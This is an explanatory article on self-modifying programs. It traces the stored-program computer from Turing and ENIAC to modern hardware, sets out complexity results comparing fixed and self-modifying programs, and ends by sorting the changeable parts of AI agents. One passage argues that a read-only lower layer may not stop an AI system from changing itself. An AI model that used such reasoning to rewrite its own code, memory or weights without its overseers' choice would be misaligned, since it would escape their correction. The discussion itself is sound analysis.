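# Self-Modification in Computers and AI Systems

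## Why can a general-purpose computer be reprogrammed when a fixed-function machine cannot?

In computing, self-modification is a program's ability to change its own instructions. It became practical in the late 1940s, when engineers began to build computers that keep instructions and numbers in the same rewritable memory. Early programmers used it heavily, but later ones mostly gave it up. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in it. A current AI system combines a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, with ordinary code that connects the network to tools. The code and weights are both normally stored in memory that a program can in principle overwrite, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers built systems that do overwrite them.

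Self-modification in an AI system means a lasting change to the system's own code, memory or weights that the system itself chooses and makes. People disagree about whether an AI system needs this ability to be capable, and about whether anyone can withhold it. Both disputes depend on the older fact that computers can take on new tasks without anyone rebuilding them.

### Three instructions and one changed number

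A fixed-function machine is a device whose physical construction sets its task. For example, a circuit wired only to add receives two numbers as patterns of high and low voltage, passes the voltages through a fixed arrangement of switches, and outputs the sum. To get a subtraction instead, someone has to rewire the circuit or manufacture a different chip.

A processor contains an adder too, and its wiring is just as fixed. But it also has a control circuit that repeats three steps for as long as the machine runs. It fetches a number from memory, decodes it (the digits determine which circuits switch on) and executes the resulting instruction. This makes the machine a general-purpose computer, one that can carry out any program loaded into it, within the limits of its memory and time.

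To see how this works, suppose a toy computer's memory consists of numbered cells, each holding three digits. When the processor treats a cell as an instruction, the first digit specifies the operation and the other two specify the cell to use. A 1 copies that cell's contents into a working register called the accumulator. A 2 adds them to the accumulator, a 3 subtracts them, and a 4 copies the accumulator into the cell. The instruction 000 stops the machine.

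| Cell | Contents | Effect or use |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 110 | copy cell 10 into the accumulator |
| 01 | 211 | add cell 11 |
| 02 | 412 | copy the accumulator into cell 12 |
| 03 | 000 | stop |
| 10 | 009 | a number |
| 11 | 005 | a number |
| 12 | 000 | space for the answer |

A second register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction and starts at 00. The processor fetches 110 and advances the counter to 01. Decoding the 1 opens a path from memory to the accumulator, the 10 selects the cell, and execution copies its value, 9, into the accumulator. On the next cycle, the processor fetches 211, which connects the adder and adds the 5 from cell 11, so the accumulator holds 14. The third instruction, 412, stores the 14 in cell 12. Then the processor reaches the zeros and stops.

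If we replace the 211 in cell 01 with 311 and run the machine again, the second cycle connects the subtracting circuit instead of the adder, and cell 12 ends up holding 4. Changing one digit in memory makes the machine subtract instead of add, with no change to the wiring.

The contents of cell 01 are also the number two hundred and eleven, and they act as an instruction only because the counter pointed there. If the third instruction were 401, the machine would write 14 over its own second instruction, which is self-modifying code in its simplest form.

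### Turing's universal machine

By 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, the English mathematician Alan Turing had worked out how much a fixed mechanism can do when only the numbers fed to it change. He did this while working on a different problem. David Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could determine, for any formula of first-order logic, whether that formula is provable. Turing wanted to show that none could, so he needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure.

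His definition is an imaginary machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A table lists, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write in the square, which way to move, and which state to enter next. One table might describe a machine that adds and another a machine that checks whether a number is prime, and both are fixed-function machines.

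But a table is finite, so it can be written on a tape as a row of symbols. Turing constructed a universal machine that takes such a description as input, along with the data for the described machine. It keeps a record of the other machine's state and position on the tape. At each step it looks up the matching entry in the description, makes the change specified there and updates the record. Its own table stays the same throughout, whether it is adding from the adding machine's description or checking primes from the prime checker's. The toy processor's cycle works the same way but is better engineered.

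Given enough time and tape, a universal Turing machine can carry out any procedure that any other Turing machine can. Turing argued that this includes everything a person could work out by following rules. A universal machine still cannot answer every question. In the same paper, Turing proved that no machine can solve Hilbert's decision problem, so no program can make a universal machine solve it.

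The promise also doesn't account for the fact that a real memory can't always grow as Turing's tape can. A physical computer is therefore what Turing later called "a universal machine with a given storage capacity". In *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, Copeland and Sommaruga (2015) apply this phrase to every modern computer.

Universality also leaves out speed, and a universal machine can be too slow to be useful. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a calculator that used telephone-style relays and read its instructions from punched film. It had no conditional branch, an instruction such as "jump to another place if the result is negative". In 1998 Raúl Rojas nevertheless proved that a modified form of the Z3 is universal. Haigh (2013), in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, calls the proof an impressive party trick, because the method needs an impossibly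 long tape and a person would finish the calculation sooner by hand. Theorists have also shown that a computer made of patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, is equivalent to Turing's universal machine, though it is impractical for everyday calculations.

### From ENIAC's cables to the Manchester Baby

ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, began running in 1945. The University of Pennsylvania's Moore School designed it to calculate artillery tables for the US Army. Its operators programmed it by moving cables and setting switches, which could take up to three weeks, according to Copeland and Sommaruga.

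ENIAC contained almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, and 11,000 of them went into a writable memory of just 200 decimal digits. Its designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, could see that they couldn't take this approach much further. Haigh, Priestley and Rope recount in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that Eckert estimated the cables, switches and number tables were in effect holding another 7,000 digits of program and data. Eckert had also found a cheaper kind of memory, the mercury delay line, which stores digits as pulses of sound travelling through a tube. With enough of that, there was no reason to keep the program in cables. With a single memory for everything, the user could decide for each problem how much room to give to instructions and how much to numbers, so the designer no longer had to guess.

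The plan for ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, circulated in 1945 as the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", under the name of the mathematician John von Neumann. It tentatively proposed storing instructions and numbers together, describing it as "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". The design also saved hardware by using one adder in place of ENIAC's many and performing one operation at a time. EDSAC, which Cambridge University built on this pattern, had about 3,000 tubes and the Manchester Mark 1 about 1,300, both fewer than ENIAC.

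The first machine to run a program from a writable electronic memory was the Manchester "Baby", on 21 June 1948. Its builders made it to test a new storage device that used a cathode ray tube. It had 32 words of memory and no addition instruction, so programmers added by subtracting a negative number. Its builders took it apart for a full-sized computer before it did any practical work. EDSAC followed on 6 May 1949 and stayed in service until 1958. The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* (1997) describes the result as a universal machine that one can specialise "by simply loading a program into store".

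### Did von Neumann get it from Turing?

Historians have argued for decades about the origins of the stored-program computer. Copeland and Sommaruga argue that modern computing rests on two ideas, the universal machine and the program held in memory in the same form as data, and that both come from Turing's 1936 paper. In their account, von Neumann read that paper before the war and saw at the Moore School how to implement it electronically, while his own main contribution was a practical way of coding instructions. They add that Turing's colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory believed the 1936 paper contained the key idea behind every stored-program machine.

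Haigh, Priestley and Rope find that the people building computers in the 1940s hardly ever mentioned Turing's theory in their discussions, which were about tubes, memory and set-up time. The First Draft never uses the word "program", and the earliest use of "stored program" they could find dates from 1949, at IBM. A team there had a test machine that could run from either a plug board or an electronic memory, and needed a name for the second sort of program. People came to describe the computer as Turing's universal machine made real only from the late 1950s, as computer science became a university subject with a theory of its own.

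There is now little doubt that von Neumann knew Turing's work. In surviving lecture notes from 1945, written around the time of the First Draft, his report on the EDVAC, he explains the universal machine clearly. He also remarks that the comparison with a real computer breaks down, because nobody can wait for all eternity for an answer. Yet he does not mention Turing in the First Draft, where he argues for a shared memory on grounds of cost and simplicity, so the documents do not show that Turing's theory shaped the design. Copeland and Sommaruga have a stronger case when they object that Haigh conflates the idea of a machine that can do different jobs with different instructions, which Charles Babbage planned in the 1830s, with Turing's idea of a machine that can carry out every mechanical procedure.

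Haigh thinks much of the quarrel comes from the phrase "stored-program concept", which combines things with separate histories. He and his colleagues divide the ideas in the EDVAC report into three groups. The first is a style of code in which a program is a sequence of simple numbered instructions that runs without human help, can jump from place to place, and can change which address an instruction works on. The second is an architecture that separates memory from arithmetic and control and does everything one step at a time. The third is a hardware design that uses delay lines, binary numbers and as few tubes as possible.

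Builders in the 1940s freely adopted some parts of the EDVAC design (its hardware, architecture and code) without the others. In London, Booth's ARC followed the code and architecture but used relays. Turing's design for the ACE kept the architecture and hardware but dropped conventional operation codes. Transistors made the EDVAC's hardware obsolete within about a decade, but processors still execute EDVAC-style code.

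### Programmable, universal, stored-program

For the question of self-modification, three properties need separating.

A machine is programmable if people can change its task without rebuilding it. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1944, was programmable because its operators could reset its switches and cables, but it was not general-purpose. A machine is universal if it can imitate any other computing machine, given enough memory and time. Here, a stored-program machine is one that holds its instructions in its own writable memory.

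A computer can be universal without being able to alter its own instructions. ENIAC is the best historical example. In early 1948, some months before the Baby ran, a team working closely with von Neumann converted it to the new style of programming. Its "function tables", large banks of switches meant for tables of numbers, became a read-only memory that held the program. Haigh and colleagues describe the complex program it then ran, which had conditional branches, a subroutine called from several places, and data fetched from addresses that the machine calculated as it went. ENIAC could do all this even though its instructions could be changed only by a person turning the switches.

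Even a machine with a read-only program can run new programs if the fixed program is an interpreter, which reads other programs as data and carries them out. Home computers of the early 1980s such as the Sinclair ZX81 came with an interpreter for the language BASIC in a read-only chip. The owner typed a program into writable memory, and the interpreter carried it out line by line. The processor's own instructions never changed, yet the machine could play chess or calculate a household budget. This is Turing's construction again, in which a fixed table of rules reads a description of another machine. Making the bottom layer of a system read-only therefore does not by itself stop the layers above from changing, so it may not be enough to prevent an AI system from modifying itself.

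A von Neumann design keeps instructions and data in one memory, as in the toy processor, while a Harvard design keeps them in separate memories. The Harvard design is named after the Harvard Mark I, which read its instructions one at a time from paper tape and kept its numbers elsewhere. To repeat a block of instructions, its operators sometimes glued the ends of the tape into a loop. Many of the small controllers in household appliances still keep program and data apart. Desktop processors combine the two designs, with one main memory for both and separate small, fast stores for the instructions and data in current use.

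Von Neumann's 1945 plan restricted how programs could change instructions, unlike the architecture now named after him. One of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked the word as an instruction or as data. A program could overwrite a data word completely, but it could change only the address in an instruction word. Later machines, including the one von Neumann's group built at Princeton, dropped the restriction.

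### A scale from fixed to changeable

Real hardware lies along a range, according to how much work it takes to give it a new task.

| Hardware | What the factory settles | How it gets a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose chip | the whole task | someone designs and makes another chip |
| Processor with its program in read-only memory | circuits and program | someone replaces the memory chip |
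| Reconfigurable chip (FPGA) | a grid of small logic blocks and the wires between them | someone loads a file that sets the blocks and connections |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel | someone loads a new program, ideally one that does the same sum on many numbers |
| Ordinary processor | a set of instructions | someone loads a new program of any kind |

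The FPGA does not fit the scale neatly. It is the only one of the five whose effective circuit can change after it leaves the factory. Loading a new file of settings can turn it from an adder into a video decoder, and it does not need to fetch instructions in either role. An ordinary processor's circuits never change, but it is more flexible in use because it can switch tasks millions of times a second.

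Most large neural networks run on graphics processors, which handle the network as data. The basic operation in a network is to multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 4 and −1, the result is 8 − 3, or 5. If the second weight is changed to 1, the result is 11. The processor carries out the same instructions both times: fetch a weight, fetch an input, multiply, add. A language model repeats this billions of times for each word or piece of a word it produces. Two models with the same layout can run on the same code and differ only in their file of weights, yet one might write poetry while the other classifies tumours. Retraining a network means putting different numbers in memory, which is what happened to cell 01 in the toy machine.

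Changing a model's weights differs from changing the number in the toy machine, which was an instruction that switched on another circuit when decoded. Weights never reach the decoder. They are numbers that the instructions work on, much like a BASIC program in the ZX81, and they can likewise determine nearly everything about what the user sees.

A model's weights can even describe another computer. Agrawal (2026), in *Qwenputer*, compiled a working RISC-V processor, a standard type, into the weights of Qwen 3.5 4B, a small language model. Some of the model's layers serve as the processor's memory. The processor runs C and MicroPython programs during the model's ordinary calculations, without an outside tool, and the model uses it for exact arithmetic. The graphics processor's circuits, the only physically fixed part of this arrangement, run a program that calculates with the weights, the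 weights imitate a second processor, and that processor runs its own program.

### A chip with the weights built in

Weights don't have to be kept in rewritable memory, however. In February 2026 the Toronto company Taalas introduced the HC1, a chip with a whole language model built into its circuitry. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which has 8 billion weights. The HC1 stores these weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets when it lays down the chip's wiring. A single transistor stores four bits and does the related multiplication, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Ordinary AI chips spend much of their time moving weights in and out of memory, which Taalas's approach avoids, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*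 (2026).

*The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, reports that the HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best for that model, at a tenth of the power. The model's output is somewhat worse because the chip stores its weights very coarsely, in three and six bits. The HC1 also cannot run any other model, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out.

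AMD (2026) announced in August that it would acquire Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors. The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, including conditional payments, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

Even this chip is not completely fixed. It has ordinary writable memory beside the read-only weights, which holds the model's working notes on the text so far. Those notes change with every word, and the user can configure how much text the model takes into account. The same memory can also hold low-rank adapters, which are a compact form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Training an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small correction to add to their output. Where the model multiplies an input *x* by a large grid of weights *W*, the adapted model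 calculates *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are two much thinner grids. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* is 16 by 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 by 16, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many.

An owner can therefore load an adapter that changes the model's style or specialises it for a narrow job, and swap it for another later. The model's 8 billion original weights stay fixed in the chip. To change them, Taalas has to alter two of the chip's metal layers and manufacture new chips. Going from new weights to working cards takes about two months.

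## What does a program gain by rewriting its own instructions?

Early programmers rewrote instructions mostly to work through lists. Suppose cells 50 to 89 of the toy processor described earlier hold forty numbers, and we want their sum. Each instruction names one fixed cell, so the obvious program has forty add instructions, from 250 for the first number to 289 for the last. They take up forty of the machine's hundred cells. A list of eighty numbers would leave only twenty cells for the eighty instructions needed to add it.

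The forty instructions differ only in their last two digits, though, and an instruction in memory is a number that the processor can do arithmetic on. A shorter program uses a single add instruction and increases it by 1 after each use. This requires one new operation on the toy machine, 5, which makes the processor jump to the named cell.

| Cell | Contents | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 120 | copy the running total from cell 20 into the accumulator |
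| 01 | 250 | add the next number in the list |
| 02 | 420 | store the new total in cell 20 |
| 03 | 101 | copy the instruction in cell 01 into the accumulator |
| 04 | 221 | add cell 21, which holds the number 1 |
| 05 | 401 | put the changed instruction back in cell 01 |
| 06 | 500 | jump to cell 00 |

The first pass adds cell 50, then changes the instruction in cell 01 from 250 to 251, so the second pass adds cell 51. A complete program would also need a test to exit the loop when cell 01 reaches 290. About ten instructions replace forty, and they would work for any list that fits in the memory.

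John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's designers, argued at a Harvard symposium in 1947 that a real problem involves far more operations than a memory can hold instructions for, but that the same short sequences keep recurring with small changes. If the machine changed the instructions itself, he said, it would take over "a burden which would otherwise fall upon the operator" (quoted in Haigh et al.).

Programmers used the same trick to return from a subroutine, a block of code that several parts of a program share. The block had to return to whichever part had called it, so the calling code wrote the return address into the block's final jump before running the block. The EDVAC design of 1945 would have depended on changing the addresses in instructions for loops, conditional branches and stepping through a matrix, according to a forwarding note in Shustek's *Message from Len Shustek re Stored Program*,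 a post to a mailing list for historians of computing.

Self-modification can replace the conditional branch. Rojas, in *Conditional Branching is not Necessary for Universal Computation in von Neumann Computers*, proves that four instructions are enough for a universal machine: load, store, add one, and an unconditional jump. His program simulates a Turing machine, so it has to act differently when the tape holds a 0 than when it holds a 1. He chose the instruction codes so that a small number, read as an instruction, means "jump ahead by that many cells". The program adds 1 to the tape symbol and writes the result into the cell it will execute next. The processor then jumps one cell ahead for a 0 or two for a 1. Loops are harder to end without a conditional branch, and Rojas's copying routine stops only when it overwrites its own first instruction.

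### Overwriting an address

Most of these tricks achieve some form of indirect addressing, which means using a memory cell whose number the program has just computed. *Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) shows how to do this on an abstract computer that has no instruction for it. Each instruction on the machine fills two registers, one for the operation code and one for a parameter. LOD puts the parameter itself into the accumulator. ADD adds the contents of the register its parameter specifies to the accumulator, and STO copies the accumulator into the register its parameter specifies.

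Suppose register 50 contains 73 and register 73 contains 8. The program has only the number 50 and must fetch the 8. If the sequence starts at register 10, it runs as follows.

| Registers | Instruction | What happens | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | LOD 0 | clears the accumulator | 0 |
| 12–13 | ADD 50 | adds the contents of register 50 | 73 |
| 14–15 | STO 19 | writes 73 over the parameter of the last instruction | 73 |
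| 16–17 | LOD 0 | clears the accumulator again | 0 |
| 18–19 | ADD 0, now ADD 73 | adds the contents of register 73 | 8 |

The programmer wrote ADD 0 as a placeholder, and the third instruction changed it to ADD 73 just before the processor executed it. If register 50 contains 74 the next time, the same five instructions fetch the contents of register 74. Cook and Reckhow point out that programs on this machine must modify themselves to reach an unlimited number of registers. A built-in instruction for indirect addressing would replace all five instructions with one step.

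### Index registers and caches

Computer designers soon provided such instructions. Some use an index register, a register in the processor. When the processor executes one of these instructions, it adds the register's contents to the instruction's address, leaving the copy in memory unchanged. To sum the forty numbers, a program can repeat the instruction "add cell 50 plus the index" while raising the index from 0 to 39. Indirect addressing is similar, but an ordinary memory cell holds the address to use. In both cases, the program changes data instead of its own instructions.

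IBM's machines followed this course within about a decade. *The Architecture of IBM's Early Computers* (Bashe, Buchholz and colleagues, 1981) describes the company's SSEC of 1948 as the first working computer that could treat its stored instructions exactly like data, modify them and act on the result. IBM's first large production computer, the 701, had a deliberately small set of 33 instructions. Its successor, the 704, had three index registers, an idea from the University of Manchester, which changed addresses automatically and controlled loops. The 704 also saved a subroutine's return address in an index register, so programs no longer had to rewrite a jump instruction to return from the subroutine. The IBM 705 III, announced in 1957, offered indirect addressing.

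Once programmers had these features, they had good reasons to leave instructions unchanged. Several users can share one copy of a program that never changes, and the program can run from read-only memory. It is also easier to debug because the printed listing still matches what the machine is running.

On later processors, self-modification can also slow a program down. A modern processor reads instructions well ahead of the one it is executing, and it keeps instructions and data in separate fast memories called caches. When a program overwrites an instruction, the new version goes to the data cache, while the old one may still be in the instruction cache or already partly decoded. Processors in PCs detect the conflict, discard the work they have begun and fetch the instruction again. On many ARM chips, the program has to trigger the refresh itself; otherwise, the processor may run the old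 instruction. The summing loop above would cause this conflict forty times, because it changes an instruction on every pass.

### Where programs still write code

The penalty matters much less if a program writes code once and runs it many times, as just-in-time compilers do. A web browser receives a page's JavaScript as text and can begin by interpreting it. When one part runs often, the compiler translates that part into the processor's own instructions, puts them in a new area of memory and jumps there. If the translation takes 10,000 steps and cuts each pass through a loop from 50 steps to 5, the program has saved steps overall after 223 passes. Operating systems do something similar on a smaller scale. The Linux kernel, for instance, patches its own code at startup to suit the processor model.

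Neal (1988) gives an example of what self-modifying code can gain in *Self-modifying code (and space/time complexity)*, a message to a newsgroup for C programmers. He considers a loop with optional steps, each of which stays on or off for the whole run. For example, there might be 20 options, with 4 of them on.

| Method | Work on each pass | Code needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test every option each time | 20 tests and 4 steps | one loop |
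| Prepare a separate loop for every combination | 4 steps | 1,048,576 combinations |
| Write the right loop at run time | 4 steps | a short generator and one loop |
| Make a list of the steps that are on, and have a fixed loop work through it | 4 steps and 4 look-ups | one loop and a short list |

Neal's fourth method achieves both low running time and small size without generating machine code, although he initially suggests that code generation seems essential for achieving both. He describes the method as writing a program in a very specialised language and then interpreting it. Its running time grows in the same way as the third method's, but with a larger constant factor, perhaps considerably larger if each step is only a few instructions long.

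### A fixed program can do the same work

Cook and Reckhow had already proved a general version of this in 1973. They compared two idealised computers, each with an unlimited number of registers that can hold integers of any size. The random access machine (RAM, here a computer rather than a kind of memory) has a finite program that is stored outside the registers and never changes. It can add, subtract, read, print, jump if a number is positive, and address registers indirectly. The random access stored-program machine (RASP), the one with the five-instruction sequence above, stores its program in the registers with the data, so the program can rewrite any part of itself.

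The comparison concerns yes-or-no problems. A machine recognises a set if it can correctly answer whether any given string of symbols belongs to the set, for example whether the string is a palindrome. It runs in time O(*T*(*n*)) if it takes at most a fixed multiple of *T*(*n*) steps on any string, where *n* is the string's length. By Theorem 1 of the paper, for every function *T*(*n*) that is at least *n*, a RAM can recognise a set in time O(*T*(*n*)) if and only if a RASP can.

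So if a self-modifying program solves a problem in *n*² steps, some fixed program solves it in a constant multiple of that, perhaps 15*n*² steps, but never needs as many as *n*³ for large *n*. The theorem holds whether every instruction counts as one step or, as Cook and Reckhow prefer, instructions that handle larger numbers count as more. They count about one step for each binary digit in a number, so a million counts as 20 steps. This keeps a machine with unlimited registers from doing enormous amounts of arithmetic in a single step.

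For one half of the proof, Cook and Reckhow write an interpreter, a fixed RAM program that simulates any given RASP program P. It first copies P into an array called MEMORY and sets two variables to zero, one for P's accumulator and one for its instruction counter. On each pass through its main loop, it fetches the operation code from the place in MEMORY to which the counter points, and stops if the code is not between 1 and 7. Otherwise it fetches the parameter from the next place, advances the counter by two, and carries out the operation. For code 2 (ADD), it adds the specified element of MEMORY to the accumulator variable. For code 4 (STO), it copies the accumulator variable into the specified element.

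Now suppose P contains the sequence that fetched the 8. When the interpreter reaches STO 19, it writes 73 into element 19 of the array, which is an ordinary change to its data. Two instructions later it reads a 2 in element 18 and a 73 in element 19, so it adds element 73. P has rewritten itself, but the interpreter's own instructions have not changed. The interpreter takes at most a constant multiple of the time the RASP would take for each instruction of P, so the total time also grows by at most a constant factor.

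The interpreter depends on indirect addressing, because it has to reach element 73 without containing the number 73 in its code. Without indirect addressing, a fixed program of 20 instructions, each naming at most three registers, could access at most 60 registers, however long its input. The interpreter also needs a writable array, because P could neither rewrite itself nor store a result if the array were read-only.

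The other half of the proof shows that a RASP can imitate a RAM. Cook and Reckhow replace each RAM instruction with at most six RASP instructions. An indirect store takes all six, and the third overwrites the address in the sixth, a STO (store) instruction, before it runs. Each RASP instruction fills two registers, so the translation of a 100-instruction RAM program takes up to 1,200 registers, and the data moves up 1,200 places to make room.

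Together, the two halves let us convert any program that rewrites itself in complicated ways into one that changes only the addresses in its own instructions. To do this, we run the program through the interpreter and translate the interpreter back into RASP code. Von Neumann's 1945 plan allowed only these address changes. On these machines, a program that can rewrite whole instructions is therefore at most a constant factor faster than one that can change only their addresses.

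Giving up other features can slow a program far more than giving up self-modification. Cook and Reckhow also compare the RAM with a Turing machine with several tapes, which it must wind back and forth to find data. They show that if operations on larger numbers are counted as taking longer, the Turing machine needs at most the square of the RAM's time, so a million steps could become up to a million million.

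Their main theorem is that more time lets a RAM solve more problems. For instance, there are sets that some RAM program can recognise in time O(*n*³) but that none can recognise in time O(*n*²). By Theorem 1, no self-modifying program can recognise them in time O(*n*²) either.

### When a program can grow

Self-modification can't make any new function computable, because a fixed universal machine can simulate the self-modifying one. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, took this as obvious and asked instead about control, the order in which a program carries out its operations. He started with simple flowcharts of unspecified operations and yes-or-no tests, without variables for counting, then let the programs replace their own operations and redirect their own jumps while running.

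Reiter proved that if a self-modifying program draws its replacement instructions from a finite set, an ordinary flowchart can produce every sequence of operations and test results that the program can. A program with a fixed number of instructions, each with a finite number of possible versions, can be in only finitely many conditions. His construction copies each box in the flowchart once for every condition in which the program might reach it. If a box sometimes contains operation A and sometimes operation B, the new chart has two boxes, and the path taken so far determines which one the program enters.

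A program that can add instructions without limit can do things these flowcharts can't. In Reiter's example, the program repeats a test and adds a copy of operation A to its own end each time the answer is yes. When the answer is no, it runs all the copies. After seven yeses, it performs A eight times because it started with one copy. A flowchart with no counter can't keep track of an arbitrary number of yeses, but this program records the number in its own length.

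A fixed program with one ordinary counting variable can do the same. The growing program had an advantage only because Reiter's flowcharts had nowhere else to store a number, but a RAM has unlimited registers for that.

### Three steps per word, and a little more

Self-modification can still save a constant factor, which Theorem 1 ignores. In 1971 the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis proved that some functions, at every level of difficulty, have an optimal stored-program solution, which no other program can beat by any constant multiple. He also showed that these optimal programs must rewrite their own instructions. His argument depends on the size of the functions' values. According to Cook and Reckhow, the specific machine he described is essentially their RASP with indirect addressing added, so indirect addressing alone does not remove the advantage of self-modification.

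In *k versus k+1 Index Registers and Modifiable versus Non-modifiable Programs* (1992), Mehlhorn, Paul and Uhrig found a gap in a much more ordinary task, copying a block of memory to *k* other places. Their machines have *r* registers, *k* of which can serve as index registers, and every instruction takes one step. The programmer doesn't know in advance where the blocks will be, so the program reads their starting addresses from memory when it begins.

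With *k* = 2, there is one source and two destinations. Each word needs one load and two stores, so every program takes at least three steps per word. Mehlhorn and colleagues prove that a fixed program with *r* index registers needs at least *k* + 1 + 1/(8*r*²) steps per word on some sufficiently large problems. With five registers, that is 3 + 1/200, or 3.005.

The extra steps are needed because three blocks share two index registers. A load or store finds its cell by adding a constant to the address in an index register. The programmer chose that constant before knowing where the blocks would be, so the register must hold an address close to the block being used. If the blocks lie far apart, the program can reach only two of them at a time.

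The program could load a few words, switch an index register to another block and then store the words, but switching takes a step. If it delays switching, it runs out of registers. Mehlhorn and colleagues divide the run into stretches of 1 + *r*(2*k* + 1) steps, which is 26 here. They show that if a full stretch contains only unavoidable loads and stores, at least one word that the program loaded is no longer in any register at the end, although it has not yet reached both destinations. The program later needs an extra step to get that word back.

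A self-modifying program avoids the problem by writing the starting addresses into its instructions. It first makes *c* copies of a short piece of code that loads a word from the first block and stores it in the other two. A single index register then counts through all three blocks at once, because each instruction contains the address of its own block. After every *c* words, the program takes three steps to check whether it has finished. With *c* = 1,000, it takes 3,003 steps per thousand words. It uses two registers in total, including the index register.

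A fixed program can do even better with one more index register, because it then has one for each block and needs only two extra steps per thousand words.

| Program | Index registers | Steps per word on long blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | at least 3.005 |
| Self-modifying | 1 | about 3.003 |
| Fixed, with one more index register | 3 | about 3.002 |

These figures exclude the 2,000*d* steps that the self-modifying program takes to write the thousand copies, where *d* is a constant whose value the paper does not give. The program saves at least 0.002 steps per word, so it is certain to take fewer steps overall only when the block is longer than *d* million words. On a block of a billion words, it saves about two million steps out of three billion, or 0.07 per cent, before counting the steps needed to write the copies.

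Mehlhorn and colleagues call their result "still quite weak". They assume in their proof that a load or store changes very little in the processor besides moving a word. They don't know whether self-modification would still help if a single load could change the processor's whole state, depending on the word it loaded.

These results are consistent with Theorem 1, because 3.003*N* and 3.005*N* are both O(*N*). Cook and Reckhow proved that the gap between fixed and self-modifying programs does not grow with the size of the problem, and Hartmanis and Mehlhorn's group found that a gap does exist. In these models, self-modification makes no new function computable and speeds up a program by at most a constant factor.

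A constant factor can matter in practice. The interpreter in Cook and Reckhow's proof has to fetch a code, check it, fetch a parameter, advance a counter and find the matching case before it does any of P's work. A program that runs ten times slower might be useless to someone who needs an answer today, which is why browsers compile JavaScript. But the block-copying result shows that a small addition to the hardware can help more than the ability to rewrite the program.

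### Finding a better program

All these theorems compare programs that already exist. Cook and Reckhow build the fixed equivalent of a self-modifying program by copying the finished program into an array. Their proof doesn't involve finding or improving a program, so it doesn't show how hard a good program is to find.

Much larger gains can come from finding a better method. A simple way of sorting *n* items compares every item with every other and takes about *n*² steps, while better methods take about *n* log₂ *n*. For a million items, the simple method takes about a trillion steps and the better ones take about 20 million, roughly 50,000 times fewer. A programmer who knows only the slow method won't get a faster one by switching from a RAM to a RASP.

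Reiter wrote in 1972 that artificial intelligence researchers were already speculating about the role of self-modification in learning. He thought that self-modifying programs might conceivably lead to better languages for describing large intelligent systems, even though they could not compute anything that other programs couldn't. It takes separate experiments, on systems that try to improve, to learn whether a system finds better methods more easily when it can edit its own code.

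## Which parts of an AI system can change, and when is the change self-modification?

In the theorems about self-modifying programs, a program is a single list of instructions, so it is clear what changing itself means. An AI system has several parts that can change. They are stored in different files, and different people usually maintain them.

A coding agent, which writes and repairs software, has all the parts this section discusses. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that controls how the computer calls the model. Many researchers call it the scaffold and count the agent's prompts and tools as part of it.

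Suppose a developer asks such an agent to find out why an online shop charges sales tax twice. The scaffold combines its standing instructions, a description of each tool, any saved notes and the developer's request into one text. The model reads this text, known as its context, and outputs a request to use a tool, perhaps to search the shop's files for the word "tax". The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

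| Part | How long a change lasts | What it affects | Who normally makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | until the session ends or the scaffold trims the text | the task in hand | the user, the model and its tools |
| Saved notes | until someone edits or deletes them | later sessions that load them | the agent or the user |
| Prompts and tools | until the next edit | every task that uses them | developers, sometimes users |
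| Scaffold code | until the next version | what the model sees, which actions it can take and in what order | developers |
| Weights | until someone loads a different file | everything the model outputs, in any scaffold | the training program of the company that made the model |
| Training code | until the next edit | models that the company trains later | the company's researchers, increasingly with AI help |

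The corrected tax calculation isn't in the table because it is the agent's product, and correcting it doesn't change how the agent does its next job. Unlike edits to the other five parts, an edit to the training code doesn't change how the existing agent behaves. It has an effect only when someone trains a model with the edited code.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of an agent by depth. The shallowest parts, called assets, include notes, tools and saved procedures, which people can usually replace one at a time. The architecture, the code that organises the work, is deeper, and the weights are deeper still. A deeper change can influence more decisions and is harder to trace or undo. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, though. A one-line rule that makes the agent check its assumptions before a long rewrite, instead of afterwards,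 could change how it does many later jobs.

Most research has focused on layers other than the weights, which are the deepest. Of the 108 methods from 2023 to 2026 that Zhou and colleagues catalogued, 51 mainly change assets, 43 the architecture and 14 the weights. Only six of the 75 methods from 2026 mainly change weights.

### Three tests

A change to an AI system is self-modification if it passes three tests: it lasts beyond the current task (persistence), it alters how the system does later tasks (effect), and the system itself chooses and makes it (authorship). Here, "chooses" means that the system's own outputs determine whether to make the change and what the change will be. It doesn't imply consciousness or intentions.

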